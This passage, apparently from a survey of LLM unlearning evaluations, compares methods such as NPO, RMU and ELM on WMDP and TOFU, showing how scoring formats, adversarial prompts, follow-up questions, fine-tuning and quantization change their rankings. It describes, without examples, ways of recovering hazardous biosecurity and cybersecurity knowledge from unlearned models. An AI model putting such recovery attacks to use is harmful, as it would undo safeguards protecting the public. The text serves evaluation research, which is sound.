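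NPO and SimNPO do not reliably achieve a Forget Quality above 0.9. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, both scored 0.00 on the 10% task.

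## Multiple-choice questions against written answers on WMDP

The default WMDP test uses only the highest-scoring answer letter, so a model never has to write an answer. Fan and colleagues (2025) added a test with written answers and found that NPO and RMU can tie on multiple choice but differ widely on written answers. They also compared families of methods. Objectives that lower output probabilities, such as NPO, lead when only forgetting counts, but RMU's family leads when damage to other abilities also counts.

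### Twelve methods and two kinds of question

Each of the twelve methods starts from Llama-3 8B Instruct and unlearns the biology part of WMDP. The NPO family (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM) moves the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from those of the original model. NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM add training to make the forgetting harder to undo. The RMU family (RMU, RR, RMU+LAT and TAR) disturbs the model's activations. RMU pushes them towards a random vector, RR turns them away from their original direction, and RMU+LAT and TAR add training against attacks. The refusal family consists of DPO (called IdkDPO in the TOFU comparisons), IDK+AP and ELM. IDK+AP trains the model to refuse forget questions and keep its normal answers elsewhere. ELM trains it to imitate how the original model responds when that model is prompted to act as a novice.

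The refusal methods used different training material from the other families. The forget set is plain text on biosecurity, but training a model to refuse requires questions, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the text as questions and answers for these methods. This may explain some of the difference between families.

For written answers, a separate classifier checks whether the correct answer follows from each of the model's responses. The entailment score is the share of responses for which it does, so a lower score means more forgetting. The prompt still lists the four options and includes two worked examples in the format "C. tiger", so the model has to write out one of the options rather than compose its own answer.

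Judged only on forgetting, the NPO family generally does best on both tests. The refusal methods are clearly the worst on multiple choice, but their entailment scores vary a lot, and DPO has the best of them. NPO and RMU have nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%. In one printed example, both wrongly choose option D. When they have to write the answer instead, the NPO model repeats the fragment "@nate" and the RMU model produces "it is not the way it is added by someone".

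The entailment score cannot distinguish such output from lost knowledge. No correct answer follows from a string of "@nate", so the classifier counts the knowledge as forgotten. Fan and colleagues conclude that the NPO family's lead in the written test therefore comes partly from garbled output.

The tie between NPO and RMU also depends on the model, and their order can change even when the question format stays the same. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) applied both methods to four base models and measured accuracy on four-choice questions. On the biology questions, NPO had the lower accuracy on two models (24.8% against 30.6%, and 26.9% against 38.8%) and RMU on the other two (29.7% against 39.4%, and 30.8% against 32.9%). On the cybersecurity questions, RMU had the lower accuracy on all four models.

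### Why gibberish still produces a letter

As an invented example, suppose a model starts its answer with "@nate" with a probability of 0.97 and gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.00004, 0.00003, 0.00003 and 0.00002. The multiple-choice test compares only the four letters, so it records A. If A is the most probable letter on every question, the model's accuracy equals the share of questions whose correct answer is A. When correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, that share is 25%, the same as random guessing.

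Fan and colleagues examined the scores (logits) from which the models compute these probabilities. In the NPO model, the scores of all four letters are close to zero and nearly identical, while meaningless tokens score far higher. The RMU model keeps the letters' scores in roughly their original range but changes which one is highest. Both models have an accuracy near 25%, but a letter remains a plausible reply only in the RMU model.

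Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, tested how much the result depends on the order of the options. They define unlearning performance as 100 minus accuracy. Moving the correct option from A to D, without changing the question, raised GradDiff's score from 76.0 to 100. The model was the same, so the rise cannot reflect additional forgetting.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to the collapsed model producing nearly the same output for every question, with a strong bias towards A. The scores support this explanation. If a model always chooses A and scores 76.0, A must be correct on 24% of the questions. Once those answers move to D, A is never correct, so accuracy falls to zero and the score reaches 100. But Liao and colleagues also write that the bias distorts scores when the correct answers are mostly in position A. The correct answers cannot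 have been mostly A in the original test, because a model that always chose A would then have an accuracy above 50% and an unlearning score below 50.

Their results contain another sign that some models choose the same letter regardless of the question. On the biology questions, gradient ascent and GradDiff have the same unlearning score to four digits, 0.7596. On the cybersecurity questions, both tie with a third method, KL, at 0.7534. Models that still responded to the content of the questions would be unlikely to match so exactly.

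The reordering experiment covered three methods, and two of them, gradient ascent and GradDiff, reached 100. Liao and colleagues also report a significant improvement for the third, but they don't list it as reaching 100. If it stopped short of 100, that suggests a weaker preference for A, where the model still chose another letter on some questions. If the aim is a model that knows nothing, 100 is a worse result than the 75 that random guessing would give.

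### Counting damage to other abilities

Utility tests come in the same two formats. Fan and colleagues use MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA for multiple choice, and IFEval (instruction following) and GSM8K (mathematics problems) for written answers. They describe NPO as much lower than RMU on the written tests but similar on the multiple-choice ones. However, a separate table gives MMLU accuracies of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU, a larger difference than "similar" suggests.

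Ranked on forgetting and utility together, the RMU family comes first, the refusal family second and the NPO family third. Ranked on multiple-choice forgetting alone, the NPO family comes first, the RMU family second and the refusal family third. Two of the three pairs change order between these rankings, for a tau of −0.33. The NPO family also leads on written questions about the forgotten material, so those questions do not cause the change. It appears only when utility is included, and half of the utility average comes from written tests.

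The ranking on forgetting and utility together is also a judgement, because Fan and colleagues plot the average of each without combining them in a formula. A developer who cared mostly about forgetting could still prefer the NPO family. Fan and colleagues rate RMU, DPO and SimNPO highest within their families. DPO gains most from the written tests. Earlier researchers saw no advantage in it because its MMLU accuracy is not clearly better than that of the NPO family, but it stays close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K.

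Including utility in the score can change which method ranks first, even if every test is multiple choice. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), GradDiff reduces Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 26.2%, compared with 28.2% for RMU and 33.1% for NPO. But GradDiff's MMLU accuracy is only 48.6%, compared with 57.1% for RMU, so RMU has the higher harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU (0.677 versus 0.640). The RMU figures come from earlier published results, so small differences in setup could explain part of the gap.

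Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, provide the most detailed comparison of the two formats. They counted correct answers to questions about world knowledge and measured how often the model followed instructions on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. These are their results for Llama-3-8B after unlearning WMDP biology:

| Method | MMLU | Correct world-knowledge answers | Instructions followed |
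|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.82 | 1,720 | 100% |
| IDK+AP | 63.59 | 1,704 | 100% |
| SimNPO | 55.79 | 39 | 0.8% |
| NPO+SAM | 51.09 | 2 | 0% |
| NPO | 50.58 | 519 | 76.4% |
| GradDiff | 46.15 | 505 | 89.8% |

Among the four methods of the NPO family, SimNPO has the best MMLU score but only 39 correct written answers, while GradDiff has the worst MMLU score and 505 correct answers. The tau between the two rankings is −0.33. A developer who used MMLU to choose the least damaging of the four would pick SimNPO, even though it can hardly answer a question in writing.

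On Zephyr-7B, the same tests give almost the same order in both formats, but the amount of damage still differs. NPO lowers MMLU from 58.5 to 43.7 and correct written answers from 1,591 to 53. SimNPO lowers MMLU by nine points, to 49.5, but its writing is largely intact, with 1,332 correct answers and 95.4% of instructions followed. On Llama, SimNPO loses a similar eight points of MMLU but its writing is destroyed, so an MMLU score is little help in judging whether a model can still write. RMU, which Gu and colleagues tested only on Zephyr, stays close to the original model on all three measures. They downloaded ready-made models for RMU and most of the NPO family, so the results reflect those particular models and their training settings as much as the objectives.

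MMLU sometimes reveals a collapse. In Liao and colleagues' tests on WMDP biology, GradDiff scores 26.9% on MMLU and NPO 23.2%, which is about chance, while RMU scores 57.1%.

WMDP material in a prompt can also change what an unlearned model writes about other subjects, even when the writing stays intact. *RA$^2$* (2026) had unlearned models write answers to two sets of 500 utility questions, one with WMDP material before each question. All of GradDiff's answers were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, and none of RMU's were. But the word overlap between RMU's answers and the original model's was 49% on the plain questions and 28% on those preceded by WMDP material.

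### Choosing "I don't know"

A model that has really lost some knowledge should be able to admit it, so Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, for "I don't know". As a control, they kept E in the same place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California." A model that understands the options should choose E much less often in the control. The results for Llama-3-8B are:

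| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | Chooses E: "I don't know" | Chooses E: irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27.65% | 71.01% | 71.12% |
| SimNPO | 28.44% | 57.17% | 57.23% |
| NPO+SAM | 26.39% | 57.14% | 57.14% |
| Original model | 71.09% | 12.14% | 2.36% |
| IDK+AP | 70.70% | 9.77% | 1.86% |
| GradDiff | 27.81% | 0.90% | 0.82% |

The six models rank in the same order by how often they choose E, whether that option admits ignorance or remarks on the weather. The ranking therefore mostly measures how much each model favours the last position, and NPO's lead in the first column doesn't show that it best recognizes its own ignorance. The difference between the two columns is more informative. It is 9.8 points for the original model, 7.9 for IDK+AP and about a tenth of a point or less for the others, which choose E about equally often with either wording.

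Gu and colleagues conclude that models unlearned with methods based on gradient ascent avoid options A to D and choose E instead. The 2025 workshop version of *Unlearners Can Lie*, which covered eight methods, had already reached this conclusion. The conclusion fits NPO and SimNPO, whose training lowers the probability of the usual answers, but not GradDiff on Llama, where the model almost never chooses E. GradDiff is also based on gradient ascent, so a collapsed model may favour any letter, and which one depends on the model and its training.

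The prompt's format also matters. The published prompts come in seven formats, which change the capitals, the line breaks or the option labels (using "alpha" and "beta" instead of letters, for instance). NPO+SAM's rate of 57.14% (four sevenths) and its standard deviation of 49.49 points across formats are what would result if the model always chose the last option in four formats and never in the other three. SimNPO's figures are almost identical.

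As a further control, Gu and colleagues shuffled the special option among positions A to E, so that a model that always chose the same letter would select it 20% of the time. NPO chose "I don't know" on 19.2% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 17.7%. For SimNPO, the figures were 20.8% and 19.9%. All five unlearned models chose "I don't know" between 18% and 22% of the time, so NPO no longer had the apparent advantage that it had kept when the option's wording changed.

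Results change again when a test scores the text of the options instead of their letters. *Leak@$k$* (2025) also adds a refusal as a fifth option but selects the option to whose text the model assigns the highest probability. NPO chooses the refusal 94.2% of the time, RMU 62.5% and the original model 12.4%. Letters play no part in the scoring, so a preference for position E cannot explain these figures directly. But NPO has been trained to make biology text improbable, so the refusal, an ordinary apology, could score highest simply because it contains no biology. Replacing the refusal with an irrelevant sentence would test this.

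Both versions of *Unlearners Can Lie* rate RMU as the best existing method overall, because it removes the target knowledge and preserves utility. But it doesn't make the model say it doesn't know. In written answers on Zephyr, the RMU model refuses 1.36% of the forget questions, compared with 1.85% for the original model. Training the RMU model afterwards to say "I don't know" raises the rate to 63.41%, but only 26.17% of the questions are still refused after the follow-up "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, steers the activations towards a state associated with refusing. With ReVa, the model refuses 60.86% of the questions at first and 45.42% after the follow-up. If methods were ranked only by refusals that persist after the follow-up, RMU would be near the bottom.

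### What multiple choice can still detect

One reply to these criticisms is that multiple choice remains useful because it can detect knowledge that a model will not write out. For example, Llama-3-8B trained with IDK+AP refuses 15% of the written forget questions, up from 5.9% for the original model, which suggests some progress. But its multiple-choice accuracy is 70.70%, compared with 71.09% for the original, so it retains nearly all of the knowledge that the test measures.

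If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, neither gibberish nor always choosing the same letter can produce an accuracy of 70%, so a model that scores that high has kept information that helps it recognize the right option. A model that scores near 25% may have lost the knowledge, but it may instead always choose the same letter, or it may have kept the knowledge and stopped treating letters as possible answers. Moving the correct options, as Liao and colleagues did, would reveal a model that always chooses the same letter, because its accuracy would change sharply with their position. Reporting the total probability of the four letters would reveal a model like Fan and colleagues' NPO model, which is unlikely to answer with any of them.

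*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared RMU and NPO on three versions of the WMDP task, called CHOOSE, OPTION and GENERATE. Both methods substantially reduced success on OPTION, RMU slightly more than NPO, but neither did so on CHOOSE. A search for hidden knowledge therefore needs more than one format, because a tester who used only OPTION would have missed knowledge that the same models could still use on CHOOSE.

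On GENERATE, RMU reduced success and NPO increased it. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' finding that the NPO family generally forgets best when tested with written answers. The two studies use different prompts and score answers differently, and their NPO models come from separate training runs. If one NPO model can no longer write about the subject and another still can, the first will appear to have forgotten more on any test that counts only correct written answers.

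## Direct questions against attempts to recover the knowledge

An unlearned model that fails a plain multiple-choice question may still get it right when the text around the question changes. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, introduce WMDP++, which extends WMDP to measure how much knowledge such changes recover. On one of their two models, the ranking of the methods nearly reverses. They also find RMU far harder to undo than NPO, whereas Fan and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark.

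### Five methods under adversarial prompts

Diamant and colleagues test RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. ELM trains the model to imitate a novice, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with learning the retain data.

Some attempts to recover the knowledge add context before the test question, such as passages or solved example questions. Others use adversarial prompts, which are text designed to make the model answer as it did before unlearning. The worst-case score is the highest accuracy the model reaches under any of three kinds of adversarial prompt. Every test uses the default WMDP scoring by answer letter.

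WMDP++ also includes 100 "boundary" questions per subject, which are harmless but close to the hazardous material. GPT-5.2 wrote them. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. These are the biology results, in percent, with the methods ordered by direct accuracy:

| Model | Method | Direct | Worst case | MMLU | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
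| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |
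| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |

On Zephyr, direct questions rank the methods in the order NPO, ELM, OrthoGrad, RMU, SimNPO. The worst-case order is RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, NPO, ELM. Only two of the ten pairs keep their order, so tau is −0.6. On Llama, tau is as high as 0 only because RMU ranks first in both orders, which means all four of its pairs agree. Five of the six pairs among the other methods reverse.

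"Worst case" is a slightly misleading name for this score, since the maximum covers only the adversarial prompts. On Zephyr, SimNPO's worst-case accuracy (41.4%) is lower than its accuracy on direct questions (45.6%), and ELM's (54.1%) is lower than its accuracy with added context (55.8%). Taking the highest figure from all three kinds of test would not change either worst-case ranking. SimNPO's second place on Zephyr is still weak evidence that it unlearns well, because that model answers almost half of the direct questions correctly and has therefore forgotten much less than the others.

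Changing the base model alters the ranking as much as changing the test does. The tau between the direct rankings on Llama and Zephyr is −0.6, and the tau between the worst-case rankings is 0. Part of this may come from tuning, because Diamant and colleagues tuned every method except ELM themselves for Llama but downloaded ready-made models for every method except OrthoGrad for Zephyr.

RMU has the lowest worst-case accuracy on both models, and on the cybersecurity questions too. But on Llama, its MMLU accuracy also fell from 60% to 40%, and the model got 26 of the 100 boundary questions right, about what guessing would give. RMU's first place on the Llama cybersecurity task is no evidence of selective forgetting, because its MMLU accuracy there is 23%, which means the model has lost nearly everything the test measures. It also scores exactly 26.57% on direct questions and under two kinds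 of adversarial prompt, as it would if it chose the same letter each time.

RMU's result on Zephyr is more impressive because the model's MMLU score fell by only one point, but its accuracy on the boundary questions dropped from 98% to 47%. MMLU has too few questions close to the hazardous material to detect this over-forgetting.

### Added context and the case of ELM

For most methods, added context recovers much less than adversarial prompts do. When solved examples precede the question, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad score between 24% and 29% on both models. Several of the scores are identical. On Llama, for example, RMU and SimNPO both get 24.67% with examples drawn from WMDP. This again suggests that some of the models always choose the same letter, so the low scores don't show that the knowledge is gone.

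On Zephyr, by contrast, ELM's accuracy on the hazardous questions rises from 26.6% to 55.8% when the examples come from ordinary biology questions in MMLU. ELM gets 28% of the boundary questions right when asked directly, which ranks it fourth of the five methods. After a few solved boundary questions, it gets 93% right, while the other four get 25%. So ELM had suppressed both the dangerous and the harmless knowledge on this model, and solved examples restored much of each.

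*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also found that altered prompts recovered knowledge from ELM, but not from RMU or TAR. RMU's output had formatting problems, and TAR lost general ability. On Llama, however, the ELM model in WMDP++ has the second-best worst-case score, and added context raises its accuracy to only 39.1%. The weakness that two groups found in ELM is therefore not a fixed property of its objective.

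### The opposite result for RMU and NPO

Fan and colleagues tested each of their twelve unlearned models with adversarial prompts. Among methods without special protection, they found GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally more resistant than RMU and the related method RR. They suggest that models unlearned with the NPO family are less sensitive to such prompts because their ability to write is damaged. ELM showed almost no resistance.

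The choice of base model is unlikely to explain the conflict alone. Fan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is the same as or close to one of the two models in WMDP++, and RMU beats NPO on both of those models. The number of attempts doesn't explain the conflict either. Diamant and colleagues take the highest score from three kinds of adversarial prompt, but on Llama that score always comes from the kind that Fan and colleagues used.

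The two groups also score resistance differently. Fan and colleagues base their overall ranking on how far accuracy rises from its level after unlearning, whereas WMDP++ uses the accuracy it reaches. The difference matters for a method that removed little knowledge, because little is left to recover. But ranking the WMDP++ results by the rise reverses only one pair, putting SimNPO ahead of RMU on Zephyr. RMU still resists recovery much better than NPO, with accuracy rising by 5 points rather than 26 on Zephyr and by 3 rather than 25 on Llama.

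A more likely cause is how well the search for adversarial prompts worked. The search tries many candidate texts and keeps those that work, and its result depends on where it starts. An older study, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), developed the kind of prompt that both later groups used and tested it on the same public Zephyr model with RMU that appears in WMDP++. Accuracy on direct questions is similar in the two studies, at 29.9% and 31.7%. With adversarial prompts, Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9%, but Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4%.

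The model and the type of prompt are the same, so the 17.5-point gap must come from the search or from other details of the evaluation. If RMU scored 53.9% instead of 36.4%, it would fall from first to fourth on Zephyr, behind SimNPO, OrthoGrad and NPO. A worst-case score found by search is only a lower limit on what could be recovered, so a weak search makes a method look stronger than it is.

Differences in utility loss point to another possible cause:

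| Study and model | MMLU: RMU | MMLU: NPO | Adversarial accuracy: RMU | Adversarial accuracy: NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 40.2% | 49.0% | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Diamant and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 57.6% | 42.3% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 57.1% | 52.1% | 53.9% | 46.0% |

For Fan and colleagues, MMLU was 60% with RMU and 46% with NPO, and the family of methods that includes NPO was more resistant to recovery. In three of these four comparisons, then, the method that did more damage was also harder to undo. The exception is RMU on Zephyr in WMDP++, where the search may have been weak. NPO also varies slightly across the comparisons, because Łucki and colleagues trained theirs on questions written by GPT-4 instead of on plain documents.

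This pattern fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of their own result, but it does not hold for every method. SimNPO on Llama has the lowest MMLU score in that half of the WMDP++ biology results, yet adversarial prompts still raise its accuracy from 26.1% to 60.1%. A damaged model can evidently keep knowledge that the right prompt can recover. Scrambling the activations may protect better than damaging the output probabilities, though neither study tests this.

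Training settings could explain the difference in damage. Diamant and colleagues chose the settings that best combined low accuracy on the hazardous questions with high MMLU, yet their RMU model on Llama lost 20 points on MMLU. Fan and colleagues' RMU model had similar accuracy on direct questions and scored 60% on MMLU. A less damaging RMU model was therefore possible on a very similar base model, but nobody knows how it would have done on WMDP++. The two studies' NPO models are much closer on both measures.

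The methods within each study differ in which weights they train as well as in their objectives. Fan and colleagues took many of their remaining settings from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), where RMU and TAR change all of the model's weights, while GradDiff, RR and ELM train a small set of added weights. In WMDP++, OrthoGrad also trains only added weights. Neither study separates the effect of this choice from that of the objective.

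Running the same prompt search several times on both groups' RMU and NPO models would settle most of this. Fan and colleagues have released their models, so the experiment is feasible.

### Ordinary follow-up questions

A user can recover some of the knowledge without a specially designed prompt. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, asked the models WMDP questions, and then told them to reconsider their answers.

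On Llama, NPO with a retain term rose from 25% on the first answer to 53% on the second, while RMU stayed at 27%. On Zephyr, NPO rose from 25% to 37%, and RMU fell from 32% to 29%. On both models, the ranking therefore reverses from NPO ahead on the first answer to RMU ahead on the second.

Lucky guesses can't explain NPO's recovery on Llama. The model changed its answer on 32.6% of the questions and its accuracy rose by 27.4 points, so at least 84% of the changes went from a wrong answer to the right one. If the model had changed its wrong answers at random, it would have picked the right one a third of the time.

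Utility loss can't explain RMU's advantage here either. On Llama, the MMLU score was 55% after RMU and 30% after NPO, compared with 57% for the original model. The NPO model recovered the knowledge despite being more damaged, contrary to the pattern in the adversarial tests.

Pan and Wang interpret RMU's stability as rigidity rather than erasure. A model that ignores follow-up questions will look stable whether or not it still has the knowledge. When they told the Llama model that its answer was wrong, the version unlearned with RMU changed only 18% of its wrong answers, while the original model changed nearly all of them.

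But in another of their tests, the model could not repeat a wrong answer, because they removed the option it had chosen and made it pick from the other three, where guessing gives 33%. RMU scored 37% on Llama and 35% on Zephyr, compared with 61% and 51% for NPO with a retain term. Rigidity is therefore not the whole explanation. RMU hides the knowledge from this test better than NPO does, although adversarial prompts can still recover some of it.

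Pan and Wang also preceded the test question with a longer dialogue in which a simulated user corrected the model's mistakes. NPO's score on Llama recovered slightly, from 26% to 30%, after questions about the hazardous biology. RMU's score fell to 24.67%, the same as in WMDP++ when solved WMDP examples came before the question.

The RMU model's MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 23% after the same biology dialogue, but rose to 61% after an unrelated one. Biology material in the conversation seems to disable the model on every subject. Anyone who measured only the hazardous questions would mistake this breakdown for stronger forgetting.

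### Retraining on forgotten and unrelated data

The tests described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Fan and colleagues also retrained the unlearned models on the forget set for 100 steps and, separately, fine-tuned them for 250 steps on unrelated tasks: solving mathematics problems, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

NPO's family generally held up better when retrained on forget data, and RMU's when fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For the latter, the clearest contrast was between NPO and RMU on multiple choice. In the 2027 version of the study, Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. The figures are multiple-choice accuracies on WMDP, so lower is better:

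| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Forget data | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 60% | 32% |
| Sentence relations | 70% | 35% |
| Review sentiment | 53% | 36% |

The reversal appears again. NPO leads by 10 points after retraining on forget data, while RMU leads by 17 to 35 points after unrelated training. Fan and colleagues say retraining on forget data is generally the more severe test, but for NPO on Qwen, training on the sentence task restores just as much knowledge. They did not repeat the adversarial prompts on Qwen, so this check doesn't bear on the conflict with WMDP++.

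Broken output could explain why unrelated training restores so much of the NPO model's biology knowledge. Before the further training, the NPO model on Qwen solved none of the mathematics problems in Fan and colleagues' utility test, while the RMU model solved 90%. Training on any normal task may repair the NPO model's ability to give a sensible answer and so make the hidden biology knowledge usable again, though nobody has tested this directly.

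Łucki and colleagues found a different pattern on Zephyr. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples from the retain set raised RMU to 61.6% and NPO to 52.7%, so RMU was the weaker method even though the examples did not overlap with the forget set. The retain set covers material such as general biology, which is much closer to the forgotten subject than film reviews are. The ranking may therefore depend on how distant the "unrelated" data is from the forgotten subject. Fine-tuning on a few forget-set examples raised RMU to 62.4% and NPO to 47.4%, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' results.

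The length of retraining could also matter. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that more than 100 steps of retraining on forget data can reverse NPO's forgetting of news articles from MUSE. Fan and colleagues stop at 100 steps, so their WMDP comparison may measure how quickly a model unlearned with NPO recovers the knowledge, but not how much it would eventually recover.

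Even quantization can reverse the ranking of NPO and RMU. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, Fan and colleagues measured remaining knowledge scores of 2.1 for NPO and 24.4 for RMU at full precision. At 4 bits, NPO's score rose to 30.3 and RMU's fell to 8.2. RMU's lower score does not show better unlearning, because its knowledge of the retain set also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. On WMDP, the same quantization changed each method's multiple-choice accuracy by at most one point.

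### Resistance to recovery and generalization

Whether these results are evidence about generalization depends on what the recovery attempt changes. An adversarial prompt changes only the input, so if it doesn't supply the answer, a correct reply shows that forgetting did not extend to that wording. But someone searched for a wording that works, so the score describes the weakest point found rather than the model's response to a typical new question.

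In a hypothetical example, method A leaves 5% accuracy on ordinary rewordings, but one unusual prompt raises it to 60%. Method B leaves 20% on ordinary rewordings, and no prompt raises it above 25%. A generalizes better to the questions most users ask, while B is safer against a determined attacker. Resistance to attack may matter more for hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well unlearning generalizes to ordinary questions. Pan and Wang's request to reconsider is closer to ordinary use, since anyone might type it.

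Fine-tuning tests something different from prompting because it changes the model's weights. A method could make a model fail on every phrasing of a question and still leave the knowledge recoverable with a few training steps. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to adversarial prompts is more closely related to resistance to retraining on forget data than to resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. NPO and RMU also swap ranks between the two kinds of training, which should not happen if all three kinds of resistance reflected one underlying depth of forgetting.

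Developers can also add protection against recovery to an existing unlearning objective. In Fan and colleagues' tests, most of the protected methods, including NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR, withstood both kinds of training better; RMU+LAT was the exception. NPO+IRM had some advantage in one test because its unlearning stage already used the mathematics problems that appear in the later fine-tuning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that an extra stage after unlearning reduced recovery on TOFU for GradDiff, NPO, RMU and a fourth method, whether the model was retrained on forgotten material or fine-tuned on harmless instructions. A ranking of the plain objectives on these tests may therefore change once developers add such protection.

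## Paraphrased, inverted and multi-step questions

Unlearning methods can be less effective on reworded questions than on the questions used in training, and their ranking can also change. Weaker forgetting doesn't imply a new ranking, because if every method loses half its effect on paraphrases, the best method is still the best. Papers on generalization often report weaker forgetting, which readers can easily take as evidence about which method to choose.

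### One fact in five questions

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and trains it only on the direct question. A tester could then ask about the fact in other ways:

| Probe | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Paraphrased | Which city is Australia's seat of government? | Canberra |
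| Inverted | Canberra is the capital of which country? | Australia |
| Blank-filling | The capital of Australia is ____. | Canberra |
| Two-step | Which lake lies in the centre of Australia's capital? | Lake Burley Griffin |

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of "Canberra" as a reply to the direct question. The paraphrase and the fill-in-the-blank prompt have the same answer, so the effect may well carry over to them. The answer to the inverted question is "Australia", which the training never made less likely. The answer to the two-step question is the name of a lake, and the model can use the link between Australia and Canberra to find it without writing "Canberra". RMU, which doesn't target particular answers, might affect all five prompts.

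A wrong answer to the two-step question doesn't prove that unlearning removed knowledge of the capital, because the model may never have learned about the lake or may be bad at combining facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models answered 82% to 85% of single-step questions correctly before any unlearning, but only 60% to 66% of multi-step ones. A low score on a harder probe is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's score on the same probe.

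### Reworded questions

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench, a benchmark that measures whether forgetting extends to knowledge that the unlearning data only implies. In one test, the researchers applied 13 methods to Llama-2-7B to make it forget 5% of the TOFU authors. The unlearning data is TOFU's original questions, and the held-out probes are reworded versions that come with the dataset. The methods include gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain term, but not RMU.

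The table gives the probability of the stored answer, adjusted for its length, and the word overlap with it. Both are percentages.

| Method | Probability, direct | Probability, reworded | Overlap, direct | Overlap, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 14.6 | 12.3 | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 | 73.2 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 47.3 |
| DPO | 92.2 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
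| Task vector | 78.7 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 45.4 |
| PerMU | 39.2 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 29.0 |

DPO here means refusal training. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. PerMU, Wang and colleagues' own method, is not one of the 13. It adds noise to the words that name the subject of a question and trains the model towards the answers it gives when it can't recognize the subject.

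Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods generalize poorly, but every method in the table scores lower on the reworded questions than on the direct ones. These lower scores don't show that the methods forgot more, because the original model had memorized the exact wording and probably did worse on reworded questions even before unlearning. Without the original model's scores on both sets, it is unclear how much of each method's gap comes from unlearning.

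The table shows that most of the methods caused little forgetting to begin with. After gradient ascent, the model still gives the stored answer a probability of 83% on the questions used in training, compared with 15% for a retain model. This may be because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods would keep a similar level of utility. When a method causes so little forgetting, it is hard to tell whether the forgetting generalizes.

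Rewording the questions changes the order of the 13 methods somewhat. The rankings on direct and reworded questions have a tau of 0.64 when methods are scored by probability and 0.51 when they are scored by word overlap. Scored by probability, gradient ascent stays ahead of NPO on both kinds of question. Scored by overlap, NPO leads on direct questions and gradient ascent leads on reworded ones, but neither lead exceeds 2.2 points. Changing the metric changes the order more than rewording does, since the probability and overlap rankings on the same direct questions have a tau of only 0.21.

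In UGBench, a model trained with DPO to forget 1% of TOFU still gives reworded answers to the original questions a probability of 17.48%. When the questions are reworded too, the probability rises only to 17.91%. For the other methods for which Wang and colleagues report both figures, the probabilities range from 9% to 14% on the original questions and rise by between 0.3 and 1.2 points when the questions are reworded.

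These numbers are hard to interpret because the comparison has no retain model. In a different test on the same 1% task, a retain model gives the stored answer a probability of 15.48% when the question is reworded. The answers differ, so this is only a rough reference point, but it suggests that 17.48% may be close to what a model that never learned the facts would show.

Wang and colleagues also examined a model unlearned with gradient ascent and found that the first word of the correct answer rises quickly in the ranking of candidate words at the middle layers. This is better evidence of remaining knowledge than a probability without a baseline, but it covers only one method, so it can't be used to compare methods.

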